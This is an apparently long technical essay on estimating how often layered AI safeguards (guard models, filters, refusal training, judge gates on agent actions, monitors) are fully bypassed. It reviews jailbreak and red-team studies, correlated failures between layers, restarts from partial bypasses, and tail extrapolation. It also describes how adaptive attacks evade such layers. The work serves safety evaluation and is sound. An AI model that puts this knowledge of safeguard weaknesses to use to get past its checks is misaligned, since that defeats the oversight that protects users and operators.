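The guard model provided nearly all of the protection on Vicuna, so its failure rate is the obvious basis for a bound, but that rate differed widely between two automated attacks. Under the first attack, it let through 3% of behaviors in 300 attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. It let through 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second attack, which worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts per behavior.

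The two attacks differ even more in how much the guard model reduced their success. It cut the original attack's success rate from 74% of behaviors to 3%, but the second attack's rate only fell from 22% to 19%. This comparison may understate the guard model's effect, because attacks on a safeguard in the main experiment started from what had already worked on the unprotected model. Even so, an analyst who had used the original attack to estimate the completion probability at the last layer would have badly underestimated it for the second attack.

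The limit also depended on the attack for Llama 2. Prompts found by searching against the aggregator worked better even on the unprotected model than prompts found by searching against that model directly. In one run, they succeeded on 42% of behaviors, compared with 15% for the prompts from the direct search. A limit based on the direct search would therefore have been far too low, even for the unprotected model.

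The seven-layer stack on Llama 2 had no failures in 300 attempts, which gives a zero-failure bound of 1%. But the 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 behaviors. If the runs are correlated at 0.3, as they were on the unprotected model, they are equivalent to about 186 independent attempts, and the bound rises to 1.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the result as no successful attack found within their search budget.

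Applying these figures to a current commercial system would be risky because the models are small and old, the 100 behaviors come from one benchmark, and each attack was a single exchange. Grading errors also obscure the smaller differences between safeguards. The method works best on weak safeguards, because a layer that almost never fails provides too few failures to show what those failures have in common. On Llama 2, two runs appeared to confirm the Vicuna result that no pair failed together more often than chance in the search would explain, but the third run made the comparison too noisy to support any conclusion.

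### Do current models make more independent layers?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers more recent evidence from a related problem. AI agents can take actions such as deleting a database, so developers put gates in front of them that check each proposed action. Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One gate was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the text. The other four were language models acting as judges, including recent Claude models and GPT-5.5.

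Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

An action that got past one Claude judge had a 49% chance of getting past the other, while an action that got past the rules had a 9% chance of getting past the judge. Using a judge from another company made little difference once Yang compared only judges whose model versions he could verify.

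Gates that work differently therefore seem to fail more independently, but Yang does not claim to have shown that their failures are independent. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the true rate could be as high as about 18%, rather than 9%. Nobody adapted the attacks to the gates, either. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, leaving the judge as the only protection.

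A layer can also fail independently of the others and still be of little use. The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they were not designed for. Adding cloud-computing rules reduced the rule layer's overall failure rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (an action that a gate referred to a human counts as missed), but the new rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a similar trade-off in theory, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

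Yang also found that the definition of a miss could change the ranking of the gates. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its failure rate is 1.4%, the best of any judge, if those referrals count as caught, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as missed. The right figure depends on whether someone is there to review the referrals.

Safeguards against jailbreaks often combine a classifier with refusal training or with a probe of the model's internal activity. Yang's results don't show whether such pairs behave more like two judges or like a judge and a set of rules. Anthropic's bounty counts don't show this either, because they cover whole systems rather than individual layers.

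### Which layer stopped the attempt?

The usual statistical methods treat a system as a single unit and, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, take no advantage of its redundant structure. To use that structure, a developer needs to log which layer stopped each attempt, not just that the stack refused. The developer can then estimate the conditional probabilities in the product rule.

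Two hypothetical records each cover 1,000 attempts on the restaurant assistant, with no full bypass in either. In the first, the refusal training stopped 990 attempts and the filter stopped the other ten. In the second, the refusal training stopped 600 and the filter stopped 400. The zero-failure bound is 0.3% for both.

Stopping ten attacks out of ten puts an upper limit of 26% on the filter's failure rate against attacks that have defeated the refusal training, while stopping 400 out of 400 puts the limit at 0.75%. If someone then finds a method that defeats the refusal training every time, and the filter works as well against it as it did against the earlier attacks, these figures are also the upper limits on the probability of a full bypass.

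The guard model's results differed greatly between two attacks, so a new method may also be better at defeating the filter. The developer should at least check whether the 400 attempts used many different methods or small variations on one.

A log of which layer stopped an attempt doesn't show whether later layers would have stopped it too. If an input filter blocks a prompt, the model never answers it, so developers can't tell whether the refusal training would have worked. During testing, developers can run every layer on every attempt without blocking any, then send the same prompts to an unguarded copy of the model. They can then count how often pairs of layers fail together and check whether the attempts each layer flagged would have succeeded without it. If they also record the type of attack, they can calculate the upper limit that Littlewood and Strigini derived, without assuming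 that the layers fail independently.

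## Can new tests started from partial bypasses tighten the bound?

A log of which layer stopped each attempt provides evidence about the completion probability only when an attempt happens to get far. Testers can gather more of this evidence by starting new trials from the partial bypasses they have already found. These trials skip the early stage where most attempts fail, so they can lower the upper limit on the probability of a full bypass much faster than the same number of fresh attempts.

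Physicists had a similar problem when they simulated particles passing through matter. If very few particles get through, starting every particle from the beginning wastes nearly all the computation. The simulation can instead copy each particle that gets partway and let every copy continue on its own random path. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces this method, multilevel splitting, to work by Kahn and Harris in the 1950s. In 2001, Au and Beck developed a version for engineering called subset simulation, which engineers have used since then to estimate how often structures fail.

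### Two ways to spend 2,000 attempts

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on the restaurant assistant. Fifty get at least one of the eight recipes, and none gets all eight. The testers save each of the 50 conversations at the point where the first recipe appeared, then resume each one 20 times. None of these 1,000 restarts gets all eight either.

Every full bypass has to pass through a first recipe, so the testers can multiply the limits on the two stages, allowing each a 2.5% chance of error:

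- 50 successes in 1,000 attempts put the chance of a first recipe at no more than 6.5%;
- no successes in 1,000 restarts put the completion probability at no more than 0.37%.

The product is about 0.00024. If the testers had instead made 2,000 ordinary attempts with no full bypass, the limit would be 0.0015, about six times as high.

This gain comes from the restarts, not the grades, because the restarts supply evidence about completion that the original record lacked. Without them, the testers would know only that 50 attempts reached the first recipe and none of those went on to all eight. That would put the upper limit on the completion probability at 7.1% and the limit on a full bypass at 0.0047, which is looser than the 0.003 they would get by ignoring the grades.

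Restarts tighten the bound with fewer attempts because only one ordinary attempt in 20 reaches the first recipe. The 1,000 restarts test the later stage as often as 20,000 ordinary attempts would. The limit is higher than the 0.00015 that 20,000 ordinary attempts with no full bypass would give, because the chance of reaching the first recipe is also uncertain, and the 5% error allowance has to cover both that chance and the chance of going from there to a full bypass.

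The advantage disappears if partial bypasses are common. If 500 of the 1,000 attempts had obtained a recipe, the same clean restarts would give a limit of 0.0020, and the testers would have done better to make 2,000 ordinary attempts.

Restarts can also uncover full bypasses. If 20 of the 1,000 had obtained all eight recipes, the best estimate of the probability of a full bypass would be 5% of 2%, or 0.001. At that probability, the original run of 1,000 attempts would have had a 37% chance of producing no full bypass. The testers would know much more about the risk, even though they would no longer have a record without full bypasses.

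All of this assumes that the testers choose starting points at random from the partial bypasses and continue as they would in an ordinary attempt. Red-teamers already build on whatever has worked, and many automated attacks keep the promising attempts and drop the rest, but testers usually don't record the share of attempts that survived each round. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming can find extreme failures this way but can't measure how probable they are.

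### Adding more levels

When a full bypass is very unlikely even from a partial one, testers can add levels in between, such as three recipes and then six. The probability becomes

P(full bypass) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(full bypass given the last level).

Testers seldom know in advance where to put the levels. Au and Beck's subset simulation sets each level so that a fixed share of the current cases, usually a tenth, passes it. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 then takes about five levels. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating such a probability to within 10% takes about ten million ordinary samples, while subset simulation needs roughly 100,000.

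The method must also produce new cases from the survivors. Exact copies are useless if the system always responds to the same input in the same way. The method therefore makes a small random change to a surviving input and keeps the new version only if it still passes the current level. After enough changes, the new cases should resemble a random sample of all inputs that pass that level.

Eshra and colleagues used this procedure to estimate how often language models produce extremely long replies. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort on prompts assembled from random draws. The target was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. The table shows their steps.

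| Set of 1,000 prompts | Length of reply to pass, in tokens | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 492 | 10% |
| Started from replies of at least 492 | 1,022 | 10% |
| Started from replies of at least 1,022 | 2,243 | 10% |
| Started from replies of at least 2,243 | 6,000 | 23.3% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.000233, or about one prompt in 4,300. The procedure took 3,700 queries, because each later set reused 100 survivors from the one before. On average, 3,700 random prompts would produce fewer than one reply of that length.

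A rubric with only a few possible scores makes the tenth-passing rule harder to apply. If a third of the attempts on the restaurant assistant get exactly three recipes, no threshold separates the top tenth. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that such ties can bias their estimates. Testers can avoid the problem by fixing the levels beforehand and counting how many attempts pass each one.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had earlier applied splitting to neural networks, including image classifiers, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. If the failure never happens, the basic algorithm keeps adding levels forever, so their version stops and returns zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This zero is a statistical estimate and does not prove that the network is safe.

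### How well do the estimates match direct sampling?

The best check on splitting is to estimate the same probability by direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues did this for four combinations of model and behavior, two involving long replies and two involving repetitive ones. For each combination, the average of five runs of their method fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

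Their results also show that a behavior can be rare in one model and routine in another. On prompts from the same source, Qwen3-14B had an estimated 0.0039 probability of writing at least 20,000 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning did so on all 200 prompts tried. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the behavior was so common that the researchers didn't need splitting. Long and repetitive replies waste money but aren't harmful in themselves, so the study is evidence that the arithmetic works on language models, but not that anyone can grade progress toward a jailbreak.

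Wang and colleagues came closer to that problem. They ran an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another model, Llama Guard, judged the responses. Their data covered 2,016 requests, about half harmful, with 20 turns of conversation for each. A response counted as a jailbreak if the judge gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. They scored severity by the position of the judge's internal activity along the single line that best captured the differences between responses.

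Their estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. But the reference probabilities came from a finite sample and were uncertain by about 27.9% either way, so the agreement doesn't show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%. The attack also succeeded 5–25% of the time, so the events were not rare for an attacker. The researchers obtained small probabilities by assuming that only a small share of users, such as one in 1,000, were attackers.

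The method would be hard to apply to a safeguard that nobody has fully bypassed. The score picks out a region of suspicious responses, and Wang and colleagues convert the probability of that region into a probability of jailbreak with

P(jailbreak) = P(region) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of responses in the region that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of all jailbreaks that fall in the region. Measuring either requires a collection of known jailbreaks. The conversion also depends on the attack. Estimates for a second attack were off by about 42% when they used the precision and recall measured for the first. Measuring both again for the second attack reduced the error to 2.93%.

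Wang and colleagues also prove what they call a uniform upper bound, which limits the estimate rather than the true probability of a jailbreak. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 0.0001 would therefore imply a true probability of at least 0.000005, but the theorem allows the true probability to be far higher than the estimate. A developer who wants to claim that a full bypass is unlikely needs an upper limit on the true probability instead.

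Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on much rarer events, using a benchmark that Wu and Hilton created in 2025. Wu and Hilton directly measured how often small language models, given random inputs, would pick a particular token as the most likely next one, by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Parulekar and Liu used tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their severity score was the gap between the model's score for the target token and its score for the highest-scoring other token.

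Some of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that produce the target token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another of their methods avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Splitting had less bias than that method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on models with one and four layers and about as well on a model with two. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the method that tended to estimate too high did better. The second comparison is more relevant to a safety bound, where an underestimate is the worse mistake.

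Even 4.3 billion samples are barely enough for the lowest probabilities in this range. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times on average, so the estimate used as ground truth has a standard error of about 48% of its value. The models had at most four layers, and the inputs were strings of independent random tokens. Parulekar and Liu present their results as diagnostic evidence and not as certified limits on harmful behavior.

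In all three studies, researchers could confirm the estimates only where direct sampling was also feasible. Where direct sampling isn't feasible, which is where splitting is most useful, a tester has to rely on the method's assumptions.

### A score that leads the wrong way

A severity score helps only if high-scoring cases are closer to a full bypass. Suppose the restaurant's testers score each attempt by the number of ingredients the assistant mentions. The highest scores might come from conversations about shopping lists, which never lead to a recipe. A thousand failed restarts from those conversations would provide very little evidence about the attempts that might succeed.

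Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with a score that had worked well on images of handwritten digits. Applied to jailbreaks, it gave estimates about 0.7 times the reference value. This rough agreement was a coincidence, because the score mostly selected responses that the judge rated between 42% and 77% likely to be unsafe, below the 80% that counted as a jailbreak. Increasing the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 made the estimate more stable but left it at about 0.7 times the reference value.

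When attackers are rare, harmless queries can also inflate the estimate, even if very few of them cross the score's threshold. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and a harmless query is a thousandth as likely as an attack to cross the threshold, about as many harmless queries as attacks will cross it. The estimated probability of a jailbreak will then be about twice the true one.

### Fifty starting points are not a thousand

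The limit of 0.00024 treated the 1,000 restarts as independent, but they came from only 50 conversations. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 produces an unusual conversation that goes on to a full bypass half the time, and that every other partial bypass is a dead end. The true probability of a full bypass is then 0.0005, about twice the limit. But there is a 37% chance that none of the original 1,000 attempts produces an unusual conversation, and then every restart fails. A limit calculated this way would therefore be wrong at least 37% of the time, instead of the intended maximum of 5%.

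The correction for families of similar prompts also works for restarts from the same conversation. With 20 restarts per conversation, the testers divide 1,000 by 1 + 19*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between restarts within a conversation.

| Correlation | Equivalent independent restarts | Limit on a full bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.00024 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 0.0016 |
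| 1 | 50 | 0.0047 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the restarts no longer give a tighter limit than 2,000 independent ordinary attempts, which gave 0.0015. At a correlation of 1, each conversation either always completes or never does, so repeating it adds nothing to the original record. The example with the unusual conversation has a correlation of about 0.5, which would raise the limit to 0.0025, safely above the true probability.

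When every restart fails, testers can't tell from the failures alone how correlated successes would be, but they can look at intermediate results. If most of the restarts that reached a fourth recipe came from three of the 50 conversations, the correlation is probably high.

Adding starting points helps more than adding restarts from the same ones. If only five of the original attempts had obtained a recipe, the simple calculation would give a low limit of 0.00004, but it would be based on 200 restarts from each of only five conversations. Making more ordinary attempts first would give the testers more conversations to restart from but leave them fewer restarts.

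Simulations have similar problems. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) note that subset simulation usually generates new cases that depend on one another, and that too few samples at a level can make the estimate very inaccurate. In one variant of the method, the search can settle on one way for the system to fail and neglect the others. This is a serious risk for safeguards, because the easiest attacks to find may all exploit one weakness while a full bypass requires another.

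New cases can also become unlike anything that could happen in practice. Parulekar and Liu changed the model's internal activity directly rather than its input text, because small changes are much easier to make there, but some of the resulting states may not correspond to any text. They traced their worst underestimates mainly to an inaccurate description of which internal states were typical, and found little sign that correlated cases caused them. A tester who edits a saved conversation by hand before resuming it takes a similar risk, because ordinary attempts might never have produced the edited conversation.

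### Routes that skip the partial stage

Restarts test only the routes that pass through their starting points. For example, if the first stage were "the output filter blocked a recipe", the 1,000 restarts would be no evidence about methods that never trigger the filter. Only the 1,000 original attempts would test those methods, so the limit for both routes together would be above 0.003, more than twice the limit from 2,000 ordinary attempts.

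Counting recipes at every level closes this gap, but the restarts could still miss a method that gets all eight in a single reply. If conversations that start with one recipe rarely lead to the kind of request that method uses, few starting points will resemble the successful attack. A sensible plan would keep part of the budget for ordinary attempts and use some of the rest to start from partial bypasses found by different methods.

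### Random prompts and determined attackers

A probability estimated by splitting applies to the process that generated the first attempts. Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from 40 tokens, using random numbers to select them from another language model's vocabulary. When they changed which model supplied the vocabulary, the estimated chance that Nemotron Nano 9B would write at least 20,000 tokens fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. They describe these estimates as "controlled reference measures", which are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behavior happens in real use.

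Wang and colleagues' probability refers to a whole population of users. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and the attack works 10% of the time, the probability across all users is 0.01%. That figure might help a company predict how many incidents to expect, but it greatly understates a particular attacker's chance of success, which is 10%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures the elicitation probability of one fixed query, which doesn't measure how easily an attacker could find a better one. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines risk as a function of the attacker's search budget. For each budget, it takes the highest probability of a harmful continuation among all the prompts found within that budget. This number never falls as the search goes on, whereas a probability under a fixed distribution of prompts doesn't depend on how many prompts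 the tester draws.

In the restart example, the limit also depends on the attacker. The limit of 0.00024 applies to someone who starts from nothing and proceeds as the testers did, and it includes the 95% of attempts that never got a first recipe. An attacker who already has one of the 50 saved conversations can skip that stage, so the relevant limit is the one on the completion probability, about 0.003 per try at 95% confidence if the restarts were independent.

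## Can graded scores be extrapolated to a full bypass nobody has seen?

Extrapolation estimates how often a full bypass would happen using only the scores that testers already have. If higher scores become rarer in a regular way, an analyst can continue the trend past the highest score on record. Restarting from partial bypasses, by contrast, takes many new trials and deliberately produces more serious failures, which can be dangerous.

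Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on the restaurant assistant. Forty attempts yield at least four of the eight recipes, eight yield at least six, and none yields all eight. So one in five of the attempts that yielded at least four recipes yielded at least six. If the same ratio holds for the last two recipes, we would expect 8/5, or 1.6, full bypasses per 10,000 attempts. The zero-failure bound is 3 per 10,000.

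### A ratio from eight attempts

The last two recipes may be harder or easier to get than the two before them. If one in 20 attempts that get six recipes goes on to get all eight, the expected number of full bypasses is 0.4 per 10,000. If one in three does, it is 2.7. None of the eight attempts that got six recipes got all eight, which is some evidence against the one-in-three rate. The chance of that result was 4% at one in three and 66% at one in 20.

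Even if the ratio is constant, its value is uncertain, because eight successes out of 40 are compatible with anything from 9% to 36%. The extrapolation also starts from those same eight attempts, so a count that is high or low by chance distorts the forecast twice. Allowing for both effects, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.9 full bypasses per 10,000.

This interval doesn't use the fact that none of the eight attempts became a full bypass. Including that fact lowers the best estimate to 1.1 and gives a 95% upper limit of about 3, the same as the zero-failure bound. So the extrapolation hasn't tightened the bound, even though we assumed a constant ratio.

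More attempts would make the ratio more precise but also make the extrapolation less necessary. In 100,000 attempts with the same proportions, 80 would reach six recipes, and we would expect 16 full bypasses. If there were still none, the assumption of a constant ratio would almost certainly be wrong.

### The shape of the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. A common version starts by choosing a high threshold and measuring how far each score above it exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the probability that such a score exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is approximately

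(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *σ* measures how far the scores typically extend past the threshold. The shape *ξ* describes how quickly scores become rarer as they rise. When *ξ* is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), so each further point makes a score rarer by the same factor, as in the constant-ratio forecast. When *ξ* is positive, that factor shrinks as scores rise, so very high scores are more common. When *ξ* is negative, scores have a maximum possible value.

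The choice of shape matters a great deal in the restaurant example. Each row of this table treats the number of recipes as a continuous score and fits the counts of 40 and eight exactly.

| Shape *ξ* | Full bypasses expected per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |

Only the scores above the threshold help estimate the shape. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls their number the effective sample size, which is 40 here rather than 10,000. If the true shape is 0, an estimate from 40 continuous scores has a standard error of about 0.16, so it could easily come out at −0.3 or 0.3. Those shapes give forecasts of 0.3 and 2.7, respectively.

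Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models' tail shapes takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold from each model. In a pilot, Zhou scored the toxicity of one model's replies to 2,000 prompts, with and without noise added to its input. The two shapes differed by 0.28, but each estimate used only 100 scores. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of how well the curve fits, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the estimated shape is right.

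### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to forecast unseen safeguard failures. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied how a small test could predict what happens when a model receives far more queries after its release. As a graded score, they used the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behavior. They chose it because the highest probabilities show how close the test came to a failure, even when the model refuses every query on the first try.

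Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p* but has no upper limit. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. A straight line on this plot corresponds to a shape of 0, which statisticians call a Gumbel tail.

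For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight line it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The highest elicitation probability should therefore be about 10^−2.7 (0.2%) among 10,000 queries and about 10^−1.8 (1.7%) among 100,000.

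To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made forecasts from the small sets and checked them against the large ones, using two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model) instead of concentrating on the highest.

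The table gives the typical factor by which each method's forecasts were wrong, converted from the average errors in the paper.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Since the typical error was a factor much larger than ten, the other 28% must have been typically off by a factor of more than 2,000. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, and forecasts differed from the truth by less than two percentage points on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the typical error, from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to 22 with 1,000.

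The second row of the table is the most relevant to a full bypass. Jones and colleagues chose thresholds from 10% to 90% and forecast the share of queries above each, in cases where the evaluation set would probably contain no such query. A test of 1,000 queries with none above the threshold gives a zero-failure bound of 0.3%, whether the true share is one in 2,000 or one in 50,000. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of six has a good chance of distinguishing these two shares.

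The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability are still estimates, and they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. To turn a forecast into such a limit, a developer would have to add a margin large enough to cover the worst errors. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

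Forecasts may be more dependable for comparing options. In one experiment, researchers with a fixed budget used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, one better and one cheaper. The forecasts were correct about which model would find the more effective query in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often overall. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

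Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that without sampling thousands of replies. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled replies and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. The forecasts also predicted 75% of the cases in which this probability rose from below 50% in the evaluation set to above 50% in the deployment set. Getting a reply with the right key term is still far less than getting useful answers to every question in a set.

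The forecasts also assume that attackers do not adapt. Each evaluation set came from the same process as the deployment set it was used to predict, so the two differed only in the number of queries. FAR.AI's experts assembled attacks that did far better than random ones, and extrapolating from the random attacks' scores would not have predicted this.

### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real users' messages labeled "toxic" from a public collection of conversations. The score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They report that the forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

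They trace the errors to several causes. One is chance variation in the few highest scores. With ten scores, the usual way of plotting them makes the line too steep on average, which pushes the forecast up. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only about a third of cases rather than half. Another cause is that the true tail may bend away from the straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying cause for a safety test is a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set, because it always makes the forecast too low.

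In their password experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much more effective at extracting it than the rest. An evaluation set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The ordinary prompts' scores carried little information about the effective prompts, so fitting a better curve to those scores would not have helped.

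Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model so that its scores would follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks less likely. They warn that a model trained this way could lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in one of their larger models and found no leaks in 8,064 sampled replies, compared with 388 before training. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training required large sets of prompts like those that would appear at deployment.

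*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* criticizes a different part of the original method, its use of a fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. The researchers instead estimated the probability that a query elicits any harmful answer. They found that harmless-looking changes to a query's wording could shift this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about another.

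They then used extreme value theory to predict the worst elicitation probability among new queries, and the predictions matched the results well. But the test was easy, because the new set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set. Both sets also came from randomly splitting 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request would have appeared in both.

An analyst can also extrapolate to more attempts at the same requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* does this with the beta-binomial model. It used 100 attempts at each request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

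An extrapolation's accuracy depends on the chance of success varying between requests roughly as the statistical model assumes, which the counts alone can't establish. Suppose a tester tries many requests once each, and 10% succeed. Perhaps every request works 10% of the time, or one request in ten always works and the others never do. Both would produce the same record, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, nearly every request would have succeeded at least once in the first case, and still only 10% in the second.

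Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Apart from special cases, *n* attempts at each task can't determine the success rate for more than *n* attempts, however many tasks there are. They used published results from models solving math and programming problems to see how much this matters. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the problems. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty for two sets of math results shrank to about 3%. A tester who wants to predict the results of persistent attacks should therefore make more attempts at each request, even if that means testing fewer requests.

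### How well do near misses on the road predict crashes?

Road-safety researchers have used extreme value theory in a similar way for about 20 years. Crashes at any one junction are rare, but cameras can record many near-collisions, called traffic conflicts. One measure of a conflict is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how analysts reverse the sign of this time, so that more dangerous conflicts have higher scores, and fit a curve to the scores above a threshold. A crash is a time to collision of zero or less, so the curve gives its probability directly.

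Songchitruksa notes in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* that earlier methods assumed conflicts were equally risky everywhere. The dissertation proposed using extreme value theory instead. Heinrich's fixed ratio of minor to major injuries had the same weakness as the earlier methods. Fitting a separate curve for each junction allows the ratio of conflicts to crashes to differ from place to place, and analysts don't need crash records to fit the curves.

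In 2006 Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested the approach on right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the predicted number of crashes fell within the confidence interval calculated from historical crash records. The other five predictions fell outside, but the predictions were very uncertain because they had observed traffic for only eight hours. They estimated by simulation that three to six weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash counts. But narrow intervals are useful only if the curve has the right shape.

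*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* later measured 4,189 lane changes and compared two ways of choosing which conflicts to use, either taking every conflict above a threshold or dividing the record into blocks and taking only the worst conflict in each. According to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, research on crash prediction has generally found the threshold method more effective.

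These researchers could compare their predictions with crash records. Nobody can do that for a safeguard that has never been fully bypassed, and the agreement at seven of 12 junctions is too weak to justify skipping the check. Time to collision is also easier to extrapolate than a count of recipes or rubric points, because two vehicles must pass through every shorter time before they hit each other. An attack can get all eight recipes in one reply without first getting only six.

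### Scores with a maximum

A rubric score has a maximum, and a full bypass scores at or near it. An attack that exploits a general weakness might get all eight of the chain's sauce recipes, and would have got twelve if there had been twelve. Such attacks cluster at the top of the scale, and a smooth curve fitted to lower scores can miss them.

Zhou found that a limited scale, in this case toxicity scores from 0 to 1, could also give misleading shapes. When the threshold was set so that 5% of replies exceeded it, the estimated shapes for four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested that extreme scores were unusually common. When 1% exceeded it, the estimate for one of the models, Mistral-Nemo, fell to about −1 because many of its scores were bunched near the maximum. Zhou then stretched the scale so that it had no upper limit, and the estimates for all four models were between −0.18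 and 0.

Stretching the scale works less well if a full bypass requires a perfect score. On Zhou's stretched scale, 12 points out of 12 would be infinitely high, so the fitted curve would always give it a probability of zero. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem because an elicitation probability is dangerous long before it reaches 100%. The restaurant chain could avoid it too by scoring each query by the probability that it produces a complete recipe. Or it could set the standard for a full bypass below the maximum, such as nine points out of 12.

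### A safeguard that acts only near the end

Extrapolation also fails if something new happens between the highest observed score and a full bypass. Drivers brake when they see a collision coming, so the last half-second before a crash may not follow the pattern of milder conflicts. Suppose the restaurant assistant has a monitor that suspends users once they have seven recipes, and that it works 95% of the time. The monitor doesn't change how many attempts reach four or six recipes, so extrapolating with a constant ratio still gives 1.6 full bypasses per 10,000, even though the true rate could be only 0.08 per 10,000.

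The forecast can also be too low. If one attempt in 10,000 uses a method that gets all eight recipes at once, the testers may never see it. The forecast of 1.6 describes only gradual attacks, so it would leave out that one full bypass per 10,000 attempts.

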